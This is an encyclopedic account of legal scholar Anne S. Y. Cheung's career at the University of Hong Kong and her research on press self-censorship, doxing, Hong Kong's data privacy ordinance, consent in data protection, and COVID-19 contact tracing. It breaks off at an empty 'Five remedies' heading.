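# Anne S. Y. Cheung: career and work on privacy, data governance and social credit

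## Legal training, university career and present position

Anne S. Y. Cheung (張善喻) is a Hong Kong legal scholar who taught at the University of Hong Kong (HKU) until 2024 and is now an emeritus professor there. She first researched press freedom, then online speech, privacy and personal data. She later studied China's social credit system, the set of state programmes that record and evaluate the "trustworthiness" of people and organisations and reward or punish them accordingly. She has also worked with computer scientists on software that predicts sentences in drug trafficking cases and on websites that explain Hong Kong law to people with no legal training.

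The HKU Faculty of Law's English-language profile, *Prof. Anne Cheung*, lists an LLB from Hong Kong, a JD (the usual professional law degree in North America) from Toronto, an LLM from London and a JSD (a research doctorate) from Stanford. The University of Hong Kong's *University Laureate/Emeritus Professors*, in its 2026–27 calendar, leaves out the JD but includes a JSM, a master's degree in legal research. It also describes her as "Attorney of the State of New York".

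Her doctoral project dealt with self-censorship and freedom of the press during Hong Kong's transitional period, the years around Britain's handover of the territory to China in 1997, according to her profile, *Anne Cheung, Prof. Ph.D*, at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. Her 2003 book, *Self-Censorship and the Struggle for Press Freedom in Hong Kong*, has the same subject.

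### Career at the University of Hong Kong

By May 2009 Cheung was an associate professor in the Department of Law. The university magazine, HKU Bulletin (2009), which misprints her first name as "Annie", listed internet freedom, shifting ideas of privacy and ways to prevent domestic violence among her research subjects. In 2004 she had won a fellowship from Universitas 21, a network of research universities, to study how people in mainland China mobilised public opinion under tight censorship. In 2008 the Open Net Initiative, an international project hosted by Harvard, Cambridge and Toronto, had invited her to join, and she studied blogging in China for its Asian branch.

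Cheung had probably become a full professor by 2016, judging by HKU's rules for emeritus titles. The university gives the title only to retiring staff who have served at least five years as Chair Professor, its highest professorial rank, or at least eight years as Chair Professor or full professor. Its calendar prints a chair holder's discipline in brackets after the name, and Cheung's entry has none, so she probably qualified under the eight-year rule.

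She taught Media Law, Law and Society, and Legal Theory, according to *Anne Cheung*, an older profile from the HKU Law and Technology Centre. It also lists interests beyond the subjects she is best known for, including language rights, corporal punishment, cyberbullying and children's right to play. She also writes literary prose in Chinese and has published two books, 出走 (2012) and 白日夢 (2020), as well as pieces for the Hong Kong newspaper *Ming Pao*.

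Cheung's main post outside the classroom was as co-director of the Law and Technology Centre, which published that profile. HKU's law faculty and computer science department have run the centre together since 2001. The university's profiles don't give dates for her term, but it has clearly ended. HKU Law and Technology Centre's *About*, a later page, lists Felix Chan of the law faculty and Benjamin Kao of computer science as co-directors. By February 2026 the centre had a single director, Benjamin Chen, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Media Contact Directory* (2026).

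### Legal information for the public

The centre's first large public project was the Hong Kong Legal Information Institute, a free website that opened in 2002 and holds legislation, judgments, practice directions and law reform reports. Cheung and Kevin Pun, a computer scientist, led the Community Legal Information Centre (CLIC), a bilingual website for people who could read the relevant ordinance, in a tenancy dispute for example, and still not know what to do.

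University accounts date the start of CLIC to either 2005 or 2007. HKU announced the site's launch in May 2005, in a press release titled *Community Legal Information Centre (CLIC) Website* (2005), and its completion two years later, in a release of the same name (2007). The Hong Kong government commissioned the site, and its Department of Justice helped pay for it.

The Community Legal Information Centre (CLIC) explains in plain language the areas of law that ordinary residents are most likely to encounter, but does not offer legal advice. In 2014 it covered more than 20 topics, including employment disputes, personal injuries, landlord and tenant, and police and crime. In *About CLIC*, the project team promises to give people a basic understanding of the law before they see a lawyer and to tell them where to find free or subsidised help.

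Three sister sites followed between 2012 and 2014, with money from the government's Home Affairs Bureau:

- Youth CLIC opened on 1 April 2012 with material on more than 60 offences and legal issues. To introduce it, the University of Hong Kong used questions that a teenager might ask, such as whether it is illegal to read a boyfriend's emails in secret. More than 20 videos act out crime scenarios from real cases.
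- Senior CLIC offers much of its content as sound. The team condensed 27 topics into audio clips of three to four minutes each.
- Family CLIC opened at the end of March 2014 with 19 topics, including divorce, adoption, domestic violence and quarrels with neighbours. The centre also printed 100 of its questions and answers as a free booklet.

In its press release for the family site, *Legal Information Website for Families in Hong Kong* (2014), the University of Hong Kong reported about 2,700 visitors a day to the main CLIC site and 150 to 200 to the youth and senior sites. These figures do not show whether visitors found the right page or acted on it sensibly.

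As CLIC's sites grew to more than 2,200 pages, the right page became hard to find. People who do not know that their problem is a matter of employment law, for example, will not know where to look. In 2021 the centre began work on the CLIC Recommender, which lets users describe their situation in ordinary words. According to the HKU Faculty of Law, the system then uses AI to identify the legal issues and suggest questions the user might want to ask and CLIC pages that deal with them. Cheung and Kao are the co-principal investigators. The project's member list, on the Community Legal Information Centre's *About Us* page, already gives Cheung's title as emeritus professor. It also includes Yongxi Chen, now at the Australian National University, who wrote with her on the social credit system.

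### Honours

The University of Hong Kong's research repository lists most of Cheung's honours under *Professor Cheung, Anne Shann Yue 張善喻*. The table also includes the Universitas 21 fellowship and an award from 2014.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body or subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Universitas 21 fellowship | Public opinion and censorship in mainland China |
| 2006 | Faculty Research Prize | HKU Faculty of Law, for *What Law Cannot Give: From the Queen to the Chief Executive* |
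| 2007 | Faculty Research Prize | HKU Faculty of Law, for *The Business of Governance: China's Legislation on Content Regulation in Cyberspace* |
| 2008 | Outstanding Young Researcher Award | University of Hong Kong |
| 2009 | Visiting Research Fellowship | University of New South Wales, Australia |
| 2009 | HKU Overseas Fellowship | University of Hong Kong |
| 2014 | Faculty Knowledge Exchange Award | HKU Faculty of Law, for the CLIC websites (team award) |
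| 2019 | Visiting Scholarship | Legal Research Foundation |
| 2019 | Annual Reviewer Award | *International Journal of Law in Context* |
| 2022 | Faculty Knowledge Exchange Award | HKU Faculty of Law, for the drug trafficking sentencing predictor (team award) |

Cheung was one of the university's five winners of the Outstanding Young Researcher Award for 2008. The award goes to academics under 40 and carried $150,000 a year for two years, presumably in Hong Kong dollars. The ceremony took place in February 2009.

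The repository's 2022 entry needs correcting because it names "Cheung, MK", who is Michael M. K. Cheung, a research officer at the Law and Technology Centre and a member of the winning team. Anne Cheung led that team, according to the HKU Law and Technology Centre's *Prof. Anne Cheung and her team won HKU Faculty Knowledge Exchange Award* and the HKU Faculty of Law's list of winners, *KE Excellence Awardees*, which also lists her as leader of the 2014 team. HKU introduced these awards in 2011 for research with a demonstrable economic, social or cultural effect outside the university.

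### Retirement and present position

Cheung retired in the summer of 2024. That July, the HKU Faculty of Law published a farewell to seven retiring colleagues, including her and Eric Cheung, who had worked with her on CLIC. HKU's calendar dates her emeritus title to 2024.

The faculty was slower to update its web pages. Its English profile still listed her as "Professor" in January 2026. By September 2026 the Chinese profile, HKU Faculty of Law's *Prof. Anne Cheung 張善喻教授*, gave her title as 榮譽退休教授 ("emeritus professor"), although its biography still described her as a professor of law at the university. That same month, the faculty's English staff list no longer included her among the current professors. The January page was probably out of date, since the calendar and the farewell notice both suggest that the change came in 2024.

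Her outside roles are harder to date because academics' biographies often circulate for years after they are written. The one in HKU's repository describes the legal website for seniors as still under construction, but that site was running by March 2014. The same page lists Cheung as an adviser to Privacy International, a London campaign group, from July 2010 to the "present", which probably means a time more than a decade ago. The same caution applies to her consultancy for the Taiwan Legal Information Institute, which the repository lists as current from July 2011.

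A somewhat later biography, the University of Cambridge's *Anne Cheung*, places the Privacy International research in the past, along with her committee membership at the Hong Kong Press Council, a self-regulatory body for newspapers. Both roles have probably ended.

Cheung joined the Humboldt Institute's international advisory board in July 2011 and may still sit on its Scientific Advisory Council. The institute's website still listed her as a council member in April 2025, but the same page called her co-director of the Law and Technology Centre, so it may not have been updated for some time. HKU's English profile uses the vaguer "has been a member", while its Chinese profile uses the present tense. The English profile uses the same vague wording for her membership of a working group on data regulation at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body on data and AI. That group has published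 its report, so a continuing role is unlikely.

Cheung probably still sits on the editorial boards of four journals: the *Privacy Studies Journal*, the *Journal of Media Law*, the *International Journal of Law in Context* and the *Media & Arts Law Review*. In June 2026, her biography on the *Privacy Studies Journal*'s own site (*Anne S.Y. Cheung*, tidsskrift.dk) listed all four memberships in the present tense. The evidence for the other three is that biography and the matching text at HKU.

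### Hong Kong law and personal data

Cheung writes about two legal systems within one country. *Canadian judge to retire from Hong Kong's top court*, a *South China Morning Post* report by Mok and Li, describes Hong Kong as the only common law jurisdiction in China. In a common law system, the decisions of higher courts bind lower ones in later cases, so judges as well as legislators make law. The Basic Law, Hong Kong's mini-constitution, preserved that system after 1997 and gave Hong Kong its own legislature and final court of appeal. Mainland China has separate courts and statutes. A national law applies in Hong Kong only if Beijing adds it to a short list annexed to the Basic Law, as it did with the National Security Law in 2020. Mainland rules on social credit are not on that list, and Hong Kong's privacy statute does not govern what mainland authorities do on the mainland.

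That statute is the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance, or PDPO, which Hong Kong's legislature enacted in 1995, while the territory was still British. Like data protection laws elsewhere, it covers only personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable living person. A phone number stored beside a customer's name is personal data, but the average age of ten thousand customers is not, because it doesn't identify anyone. The person the data are about is the data subject. Under the PDPO, the company, public body or individual that controls the data is called the data user.

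The PDPO works through six principles that data users must follow:

1. They may collect data only by lawful and fair means, for a purpose connected with their own activities, and no more than that purpose requires.
2. They must take practicable steps to keep the data accurate, and must not keep them longer than necessary.
3. They may not use the data for a new purpose unless the data subject freely and expressly consents.
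4. They must protect the data against unauthorised access, loss and misuse.
5. They must be open about their policies and the kinds of data they hold.
6. They must let data subjects see their data and have errors corrected.

Under the sixth principle, a bank's customer, for example, can ask whether the bank holds data about her, obtain a copy, normally within 40 days, and demand a correction if an entry is wrong. Under the third, the bank needs her agreement before it uses her account records for an unrelated purpose. An independent regulator, the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data, handles complaints and can order a data user to remedy a breach. Exemptions, such as those for crime prevention and news reporting, limit several of these duties.

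## Press freedom, online speech and online shaming

In *Self-Censorship and the Struggle for Press Freedom in Hong Kong*, Cheung (2003) defined self-censorship as the "anticipatory avoidance of sanctions". For example, an editor drops a story that nobody has forbidden because she expects trouble. Around the 1997 handover, many people feared that Beijing would rule harshly and that local journalists were already giving up their freedom without being asked.

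Cheung saw the journalists' behaviour as more calculated. She described a strategic game in which rulers and ruled both exploit unclear boundaries, trade promises, threats and bluffs, and choose when to speak and when to keep silent. On this view, an editor who holds back one story may be keeping room to publish another. Her evidence combines anecdotes, historical detail and legal analysis. Motives are hard to establish, because an editor who drops a story out of fear can always call it ordinary news judgement.

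Her definition also suggests why legal guarantees alone cannot secure a free press. The Basic Law protects press freedom, but courts can enforce that protection only against someone who has interfered with it. If an editor gives way in advance, there is no ban to challenge and nobody to sue. Chin-Chuan Lee of the University of Minnesota called the book "theoretically and empirically grounded", but he was writing an endorsement for the publisher, where criticism would be unusual.

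The idea of self-censorship as a strategy has outlasted the conditions Cheung described. Francis Lee, a journalism professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told Chan (2023) that self-censorship had become increasingly inevitable since the 2020 National Security Law, but that people should not mistake it for surrender. After the authorities accused the news site Stand News of sedition, another outlet considered deleting articles. That outlet's editors kept everything online because they did not want to encourage self-censorship elsewhere, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Finding the space to speak* (2023).

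### Judges and lawyers online in mainland China

In *Exercising Freedom of Speech behind the Great Firewall* (2011), Cheung studied the blogs of 42 judges and 13 public interest lawyers in 2007 and 2008. Her team collected 1,356 posts by the judges and 1,995 by the lawyers, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of her talk there, *Legal Voices behind China's Great Firewall* (2010).

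Cheung explained in the University of Hong Kong's *China, the Internet and Freedom of Expression* (2009) that the judges wrote openly about their own cases, other judges' cases, politics and corruption, although she had expected severe self-censorship. They would not criticise the Communist Party, and many did not use their real names. The authorities often censored the lawyers after publication, shutting down a blog that then reappeared under a different name.

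Cheung connected the judges' manner with *fencun*, a Chinese norm of decorum. By staying within the accepted limits, they could expand them. The government also benefited, because it could learn of complaints and strengthen its legitimacy by responding to some of them.

The study covers only posts that stayed online long enough for Cheung's team to collect them, so it cannot show how many posts censors had already deleted or how many the judges never dared to write. Her 2009 forecast that China was moving towards more openness proved wrong. In July 2015 the police detained or questioned more than 200 human rights lawyers and activists.

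She returned to the Chinese internet in a 2016 book chapter on microbloggers and the courts. People in many Western countries frown on trial by media. China has embraced a similar practice, "public opinion supervision", in which the media mobilise citizens against wrongdoing within the state, according to HKU Law's *Anne Cheung on Microbloggers' Battle for Legal Justice in China* (2016). But online crowds can pursue private people as easily as corrupt officials.

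### Shaming, privacy and dignity

In 2009, Cheung published an article on "cyber-violence" in China. Chinese internet users sometimes form a "human flesh search engine", in which thousands of people pool information to identify a stranger. After one such search identified a hospital pharmacist who had tortured a kitten, which was not a crime in China, the hospital dismissed her.

In *Revisiting Privacy and Dignity*, Cheung (2014) called people like the pharmacist "transgressor-victims". They have broken a social norm, or at most a minor law, and then face punishment without a trial or fixed limit. A South Korean student who refused to clean up after her dog on a subway train ended up leaving her university. An American student wrote scornfully about her home town online, and her family moved away after receiving death threats.

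Defamation law gives these people little protection, because it deals with false statements and much of what the crowd publishes is true. Cheung therefore turned to dignity, a word with two meanings that courts often confuse. One is a person's standing in the eyes of others, which can be lost through bad behaviour. The other is the worth every human being has, whatever they have done. Cheung argued that the right to privacy should protect this second kind of dignity.

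Cheung illustrates the confusion with the English case of Max Mosley, then head of motor racing's governing body. In 2008 the *News of the World* published pictures of him having sadomasochistic sex with five prostitutes. Mr Justice Eady found a breach of privacy and observed that even serious criminals do not lose all privacy protection. But when assessing damages, he called Mosley's conduct "reckless and almost self-destructive" and suggested that Mosley bore some responsibility for his own distress. In Cheung's view, this again made the protection of dignity depend on good behaviour.

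*A v. Norway*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2009, comes closer to what she wanted. The applicant had served a prison sentence for murder. The police questioned him after someone raped and murdered two girls in the area where he had lived. Journalists then reported his criminal record and filmed him from behind. Newspapers also published details of his workplace and photographs of him on his way to and from work. They did not name him, and most of what they reported was true. He lost his job, had to move to an isolated place and suffered serious psychological problems. The courts eventually convicted two other men.

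Norwegian courts rejected his defamation claim. The European Court took a different view, in three steps:

1. The reports were serious enough to engage his right to respect for private life. People who knew him could recognise him even without his name.
2. The facts were largely accurate, but their presentation wrongly implied that there were grounds to suspect him.
3. The public's legitimate interest in the murders did not justify the harm. Journalists had persecuted him while he was trying to rebuild his life after prison.

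Cheung concluded that literally true reports can violate a person's rights. The judgment only partly supports this, because the court relied on a false implication, and a report about a student who really did leave a dog's mess on a train need not imply anything false. Cheung also acknowledged that the court had not clearly separated honour from reputation, and that the defendants were identifiable, unlike an anonymous crowd spread across several countries.

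Cheung did not think privacy should always prevail. She thought internet users were right to pursue a Chinese deputy police chief's son who hit two students with his car and reportedly boasted of his father's position. In her view, serious crime and abuse of official power can justify exposing someone, but not publishing every personal detail or harassing them. She left the exact line between privacy and free expression for later work.

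### Professionals on rating sites

The same article discusses a British website called "Solicitors from Hell", which invited people to name and shame solicitors and whose owner charged a fee to remove a post. In 2011 the High Court treated the site as harassment. Cheung thought the result might be right but the reasoning was dangerously broad. The judge asked whether a normal person would feel distressed, a test that would catch most criticism. He also accepted that a post which stays online counts as repeated conduct, so a single post could amount to harassment.

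Ordinary rating sites raise a harder problem, since patients, students and clients benefit from honest reviews. Cheung and the German media law scholar Wolfgang Schulz, a director of the Humboldt Institute, compared how American and German law deals with these sites in *Reputation Protection on Online Rating Sites* (2018). They pointed out that teachers, lawyers and doctors now receive public ratings from the people they serve.

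In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects a website from liability for what its users write, so a doctor who objects to a false review usually has to sue the reviewer, who may be anonymous. German courts instead weigh the professional's right of personality against freedom of expression. In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to stop pupils from grading a teacher online, but in 2016 it required a doctor-rating site to investigate a complaint properly, including by asking the reviewer for evidence of the treatment.

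Cheung and Schulz found that plaintiffs in both countries struggle to win. They proposed guidelines and procedures that would give users a right to respond and require platforms to handle requests to correct false information. The law could then favour sites that had earned trust. These procedures would be quicker than a lawsuit, but a platform often cannot tell whether a patient's account of an appointment is true.

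### Doxing at school and in the 2019 protests

Doxing means publishing someone's personal data without consent to expose, threaten or harm them. Chen, Cheung and Chan (2019), in *Doxing*, used a wider definition that included searching for the information. They randomly selected 22 Hong Kong secondary schools and one class from each of four year groups. The 2,120 students who took part, mostly aged 13 to 17, filled in a questionnaire in class in 2018. After reading a definition and examples, 259 of them (12.2%) said they had doxed someone. The rate was 14.5% among girls and 9.8% among boys.

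Much of this doxing was probably done more out of curiosity than to attack someone. Of the 259 students, 53% had targeted someone they liked and 51% someone they disliked, and some had done both. Among those who had doxed only people they disliked, 22% had found data such as identity card numbers or passwords, compared with 3% of those who had doxed only people they liked.

Students who had doxed also had 5.2 times the odds of having disclosed someone's sensitive data, such as medical records or sexual orientation, and 3.3 times the odds of having disclosed a name. Chen and colleagues concluded that doxing makes disclosure more likely, but a survey taken at one time cannot show which came first. They also described boys as more prone to hostile doxing, because boys more often obtained home details and identity numbers. But boys were not significantly more likely than girls to target people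 they disliked.

Doxing became a political weapon during Hong Kong's protests, which began in June 2019 over a bill to allow extradition to mainland China. Police officers stopped displaying identification numbers, so protesters set out to identify them by other means and soon began exposing their families too. On the other side, an anonymous website called HK Leaks published the details of journalists and protesters.

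The Privacy Commissioner received 4,400 doxing complaints between 14 June 2019 and 10 January 2020, 75 times the 2018 figure by the commissioner's count. Cheung (2021), in *Doxing and the Challenge to Legal Regulation*, saw the protesters' doxing as an attempt by powerless people to "police the police". The complaints only partly support this view. Of the total, 36% concerned police officers and their families and 4% concerned other officials, but 30% concerned members of the public who had voiced support for the government or police. The remaining 30% concerned protesters and government critics.

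In October 2019 the courts granted three temporary injunctions. One protected journalists at the newspaper *Apple Daily*, and another restricted access to electoral registers that linked voters' names to their addresses. The third banned anyone from disclosing the personal data of police officers or their relatives if the disclosure was intended or likely to intimidate or harass them. Cheung had several objections to that order:

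- The Secretary for Justice acted as guardian of the public but obtained protection only for the police and their families. Doxed protesters had nobody to sue for them.
- The order bound people whom the court could neither name nor identify. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court had refused to allow a claim against an unidentifiable driver, because a defendant must have notice and a chance to be heard.
- It covered even officers' names and job titles, and the judge did not explain why the public should not know them.

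Her second objection has since lost some force. In a 2023 case about Traveller encampments, the UK Supreme Court accepted that courts may issue injunctions against unknown future wrongdoers, with strict safeguards.

Cheung proposed a public interest defence for people who expose anyone carrying out a public duty. Their purpose would have to be identifying that person and holding him or her to account for alleged legal wrongdoing, including a police officer's refusal to show a warrant card. They could disclose only the data needed for that purpose. A protester could publish an officer's name, but not the officer's home address or anything about his or her children.

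### Hong Kong's 2021 offences

The legislature widened the criminal law, and the new offences took effect on 8 October 2021. Ada Chung, Hong Kong's Privacy Commissioner, set out their elements and penalties in *Protecting Personal Data Privacy* (Chung, 2025).

| | Old offence | New lesser offence | New serious offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose consent was missing | The data user from whom the discloser got the data | The data subject | The data subject |
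| State of mind | No intent to harm required | Intent to cause specified harm, or recklessness about it | Same as lesser offence |
| Actual harm | Psychological harm to the data subject | None required | Specified harm to the data subject or a family member |
| Maximum penalty | HK$1 million and five years in prison | HK$100,000 and two years | HK$1 million and five years |

"Specified harm" includes harassment, threats, psychological harm and reasonable fear for one's safety. The change in the consent requirement means prosecutors no longer have to trace leaked data back to the company or public body that held them. The commissioner can search premises, arrest suspects, prosecute less serious cases and order platforms, including foreign ones, to remove posts.

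The law addresses Cheung's concern for relatives but lacks the general defence she wanted, because the public interest defence still covers only news activity. Someone who exposes an officer to help detect a crime may have a separate defence, but that would not obviously cover a protester who names an officer merely for hiding a warrant card.

By December 2024 the commissioner's office had handled more than 3,300 complaints, opened 372 criminal investigations and arrested 63 people, according to Chung. It had also sent 2,072 removal notices to 53 platforms, covering 33,687 messages, and platforms complied with more than 96% of the notices. Complaints fell from 630 in 2022 to 355 in 2024, and cases that staff found through online patrols fell from 1,134 to 87. The offences may have deterred people, but the fall is weak evidence of this because the mass protests had ended before the offences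 took effect.

Critics of anti-doxing laws fear that officials will use them to avoid scrutiny. Holly Welborn of the American Civil Liberties Union's Nevada branch told the Associated Press that posting information is one of the few ways ordinary people can hold the powerful accountable. She was not talking about Hong Kong, but The Markup quoted her in an article that also discussed the city's planned amendments. The objection is especially strong in Hong Kong, because the lesser offence there requires no actual harm and a court may have to decide whether an angry post about an officer was reckless.

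Supporters can also appeal to free speech. In the electoral register case, the Court of Appeal warned that doxing frightens people into silence, and journalists were among its targets. Before the change, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post pointed out that victims could already sue for compensation. But a victim who does not know who posted her address has nobody to sue, whereas the commissioner can now order a platform to remove it. Cheung's narrower defence would keep that power for home addresses and family details. Chung does not break down the 63 arrests by target, so it is unclear how many suspects had exposed officials and how many had exposed private individuals.

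## Data protection law and the limits of consent

Data protection law governs how companies and public bodies collect, combine and use data about people. Over about a decade, Cheung came to doubt that the law could do this well, because it covers only personal data and relies heavily on the data subject's consent.

### The first years of the PDPO

Cheung assessed Hong Kong's privacy statute in *An evaluation of personal data protection in Hong Kong Special Administrative Region* (2012, in print 2013). She examined complaints to the Privacy Commissioner, decisions of the Administrative Appeals Board, which hears appeals against the commissioner, and court cases from 1996 to 2011. According to her slides for an earlier talk, *Personal Data Protection Before HK Courts* (2011), the commissioner had received 10,465 complaints by March 2010, but the board had dealt with only 145 cases and the courts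 with 15. Of the complaints made between 2003 and 2010, 46% concerned the use of data without consent.

Two of the disputes exposed a weakness in the category of personal data. Shi Tao, a mainland journalist, complained that Yahoo's Hong Kong company had given the mainland authorities his registration details, log-in records and some of his emails. The commissioner ruled that an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, could not conclusively identify a person by itself. The one in this case led only to a telephone number, a business address and a computer, although anyone who also knew who was using the computer at the time could have identified him.

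The other dispute concerned *Eastweek*, a magazine that photographed a woman in the street and mocked her appearance. Although people who knew her could recognise her, a majority of the Court of Appeal held that the magazine had not collected personal data, because it had no interest in who she was.

Cheung also found that the public was worried about direct marketing. A cash card company had sold customers' data on a large scale, and the scandal prompted *Disclosing personal data in Hong Kong without data subjects' consent* (2014), an article on how well the PDPO prevents such disclosures. The legislature had already responded to the scandal in 2012 with stricter rules on notice and consent for direct marketing, which took effect in April 2013. That year the commissioner's office (PCPD) received a record 1,792 complaints, 538 of them about the new rules. Some of the increase may simply reflect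 that the rules gave people more grounds to complain.

### Location data

In *Location privacy* (2014), Cheung examined what phones reveal about their owners' movements. The places people visit often reveal personal facts such as their religion, since someone who visits a mosque every week is probably a Muslim. She cited a 2010 *Wall Street Journal* test of 101 popular apps, in which 47 sent the phone's location to other companies and 45 had no privacy policy. Users could hardly consent to transfers they had not been told about.

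Removing names from the records does not solve the problem. Computer scientists studied 15 months of anonymised phone records for 1.5 million people and found that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. If a colleague knows four places a woman was last week, and when, and only one record fits all four, the colleague can use that record to see everywhere else she went. The study measured how often a record is unique, so putting a name to it still takes outside knowledge, but for most people knowing their home and workplace would be enough.

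Cheung found that European and American rules depended too much on who handled the data. The EU's ePrivacy Directive required telecom operators, but not other companies, to obtain consent to use location data. A company that obtained a phone's position through GPS or Wi-Fi could therefore fall outside this rule, although the general Data Protection Directive might still apply. American federal law had a similar gap. Senator Al Franken gave the example of someone who rings a shop on a smartphone. The phone company needed consent to disclose the caller's location, but if the caller instead looked up the shop online with the same phone, the company could disclose it to almost anyone.

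She proposed three reforms:

1. The law should expressly treat location data as personal data.
2. The same duties should apply whatever technology or type of company is involved.
3. Companies should explain what they collect, how they share it and how long they keep it. They should then obtain "opt-in" consent, meaning that the user actively agrees, without bundling it with consent to other services.

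The EU has largely adopted the first. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, lists location data as something that can identify a person. Neither of the two American bills that Cheung discussed became law. At this stage she still thought that consent could protect people if it was informed and specific.

### Personal data in the cloud

Cheung next questioned whether the law could distinguish personal from non-personal data at all. She edited *Privacy and Legal Issues in Cloud Computing* (2015) with Rolf H. Weber, a law professor at the University of Zurich who had written *Regulatory Models for the Online World* (2002) and commented on a draft of her location article. Cloud computing means storing and processing data on remote machines that another company runs, often in another country. Lawyers and computer scientists contributed chapters on privacy, security,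 jurisdiction, intellectual property, biomedical practice and the ownership of information.

Cheung's own chapter, *Re-personalizing personal data in the cloud*, followed a talk she gave in 2013 at a conference of HKU's Law and Technology Centre. She argued that companies routinely combine pieces of apparently non-personal information to identify and profile people. Anonymised data, which has been altered so that it no longer identifies anyone, can therefore become personal again, as can pseudonymous data, in which a code replaces the name. On this view, almost anything that comes from a person might help to identify them. She wanted organisations to assess and limit the risk of re-identification, but she did not want to ban the reuse of such data, which medical research needs.

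### Volunteers in health research

Medical research is a hard test for consent because doctors and ethics committees take consent more seriously than most websites do. In *Moving Beyond Consent For Citizen Science in Big Data Health and Medical Research* (2018), Cheung studied "citizen science", in which members of the public contribute data and sometimes help design or analyse a study. She had set out the paper's argument in a working paper, *Moving Beyond Consent for Citizen Science in Big Data Health Research* (2017).

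One case she discusses began in the 1980s, when families affected by Canavan disease, a fatal inherited disorder of the nervous system, built a patient registry and a tissue bank. A researcher used their contributions to isolate the gene, then patented it and developed a screening test. The families sued. A federal court in Florida rejected their claim that he had failed to obtain informed consent, but accepted a claim for unjust enrichment because they had invested time and resources in the research.

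A more recent example is the genetic testing company 23andMe, which in 2008 invited customers to vote on which diseases it should study and to contribute information about their lives. Many thought they were helping to find treatments. The company later applied for patents and shared aggregate data with third parties, and when critics objected, it pointed to its terms of service and consent forms. Cheung accepted that this was technically lawful. The case supports her argument because participants felt misled even though the company had obtained consent.

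Cheung drew on the philosopher Onora O'Neill to explain the limits of consent. People consent to a description of a proposal, not to everything that may follow from it. In research with large, shared datasets, nobody can describe all the later uses in advance. The research can also harm people who never took part, for instance when a study links an ethnic group with a disease and insurers treat every member of the group as a higher risk.

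Researchers had already tried to improve consent, and Cheung found problems with each attempt:

- **Open consent** promises no privacy at all. Harvard's Personal Genome Project required volunteers to score 100% in an exam on genetics and the risks before they could join. Few people could understand the subject that well, and honesty about risk does nothing to prevent harm.
- **Broad consent** covers future research of a certain type, and an ethics committee reviews each project. Participants have little say after they join.
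- **Dynamic consent** lets participants accept or refuse new projects through a website and change their minds later. It works best for people who are well informed and comfortable online. Others may face so many requests that they click without reading, and they now bear responsibility for decisions they are poorly equipped to make.

Cheung wanted to keep consent but add duties that do not depend on it. Organisations would assess the risk of re-identification before releasing data and repeat the assessment as technology improved. Volunteers would take part in these assessments. Organisations would also store sensitive data separately and restrict how it is combined with other data. As the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had recommended, companies would publicly promise not to re-identify anyone and bind recipients of the data to the same promise.

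These duties fall on the organisation that understands and profits from the data. The duties still need outside enforcement, since a volunteer is unlikely to discover that a distant recipient has broken its promise. The working paper criticises consent models for not covering what happens when things go wrong, but it does not explain how an injured volunteer would obtain compensation either.

In January 2018 Cheung extended the idea beyond medicine, telling HKU Bulletin (2018) that the law should move to a "risk-based or harm-based regime" instead of focusing on notice and consent. Under data protection law, an organisation is supposed to choose a purpose before collecting the data it needs. With big data, the organisation often collects as much as it can and finds a purpose afterwards. Regulators should therefore ask how it will use the data, how risky that use is and who may receive the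 data next.

Her example was an American employer that encouraged staff to use apps tracking their physical activity and tied this to their health insurance premiums. US law regulated health data but not such "well-being" data. An employee could refuse to take part, but might have to pay more for insurance. A rule based on harm would take this possible extra charge into account, which a signed consent form does not record.

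### From data subjects to data sovereigns

In *From Data Subjects to Data Sovereigns*, Cheung (2023) combined these arguments into a case for data self-sovereignty, which means a person's effective and meaningful control over data about them, including inferences others draw. Her case rests on three premises.

She first argues that non-personal data can identify people. In addition to the phone study, she cited a study of three months of credit card records for 1.1 million people. Names and account numbers had been removed, but four purchases were enough to single out 90% of the people. Analysts can even use data from members of a social network to draw accurate inferences about people who have never joined one.

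This objection is weaker against the GDPR than against the narrow rulings in Hong Kong. Under the GDPR, data remain personal if someone could identify the individual by means reasonably likely to be used, so badly anonymised data are still protected. In 2014, Cheung called a draft of that definition "most sensible". Her point still holds in practice, because an organisation that wrongly believes its data are anonymous won't apply the law, and the people concerned won't know. Inferences about groups are also harder to fit into a definition that starts from one identifiable person.

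The second premise is that consent under terms of service gives people a false sense of security. Cheung cited an estimate that the average user has more than 150 online accounts, and a survey of 2,000 American consumers in which 91% accepted terms without reading them. Shorter notices don't necessarily help, because they may omit the detail that matters in a full explanation that is too long to read. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this the "transparency paradox". In emergencies, the law may not require consent at all.

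Consent is only one of several grounds for using data under the GDPR, and the PDPO generally requires consent to use data for a new purpose, not to collect it. Both laws also impose duties that apply even when a person consents, such as keeping data secure. Cheung's criticism therefore applies most strongly where a company relies on a click to justify a use of data that would otherwise be doubtful.

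According to the third premise, individuals cannot follow or control where their data go. Singapore's TraceTogether app shows how this can happen even when people know they are sharing data. Phones exchanged encrypted Bluetooth signals, which recorded who had been near whom but not where. But the government held a central database linking each user's random ID to a phone number and identity details. It first assured people that it would use the data only to trace the virus. In January 2021 officials admitted to Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Reading the original assurance carefully would have given users no extra protection.

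### South Korea's infection maps

Cheung's most detailed example is South Korea's response to COVID-19, which also shows one of her remedies in practice. The authorities combined phone locations, card payments, CCTV footage, travel passes, immigration records and medical records to trace people who might be infected. They then published the routes of confirmed patients so that others could check whether they had crossed paths with them.

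The published entries had no names, but they could include a patient's sex, age, nationality, means of transport and hospital. Readers combined these details with other information to identify some patients, then harassed them online. Cheung presented this as a failure of anonymity. One could also argue that patients were identifiable from the start if neighbours could recognise them from their age and daily route, and that the authorities published personal data because they thought the emergency justified it.

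The South Korean authorities published patients' details without asking for their consent, so patients could do little about it. The National Human Rights Commission condemned the level of detail, and the disease control agency then told local governments to publish less. They stopped posting a patient's age, sex, nationality and workplace, and began deleting entries after two weeks, but the public could still learn which places to worry about.

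### Five remedies

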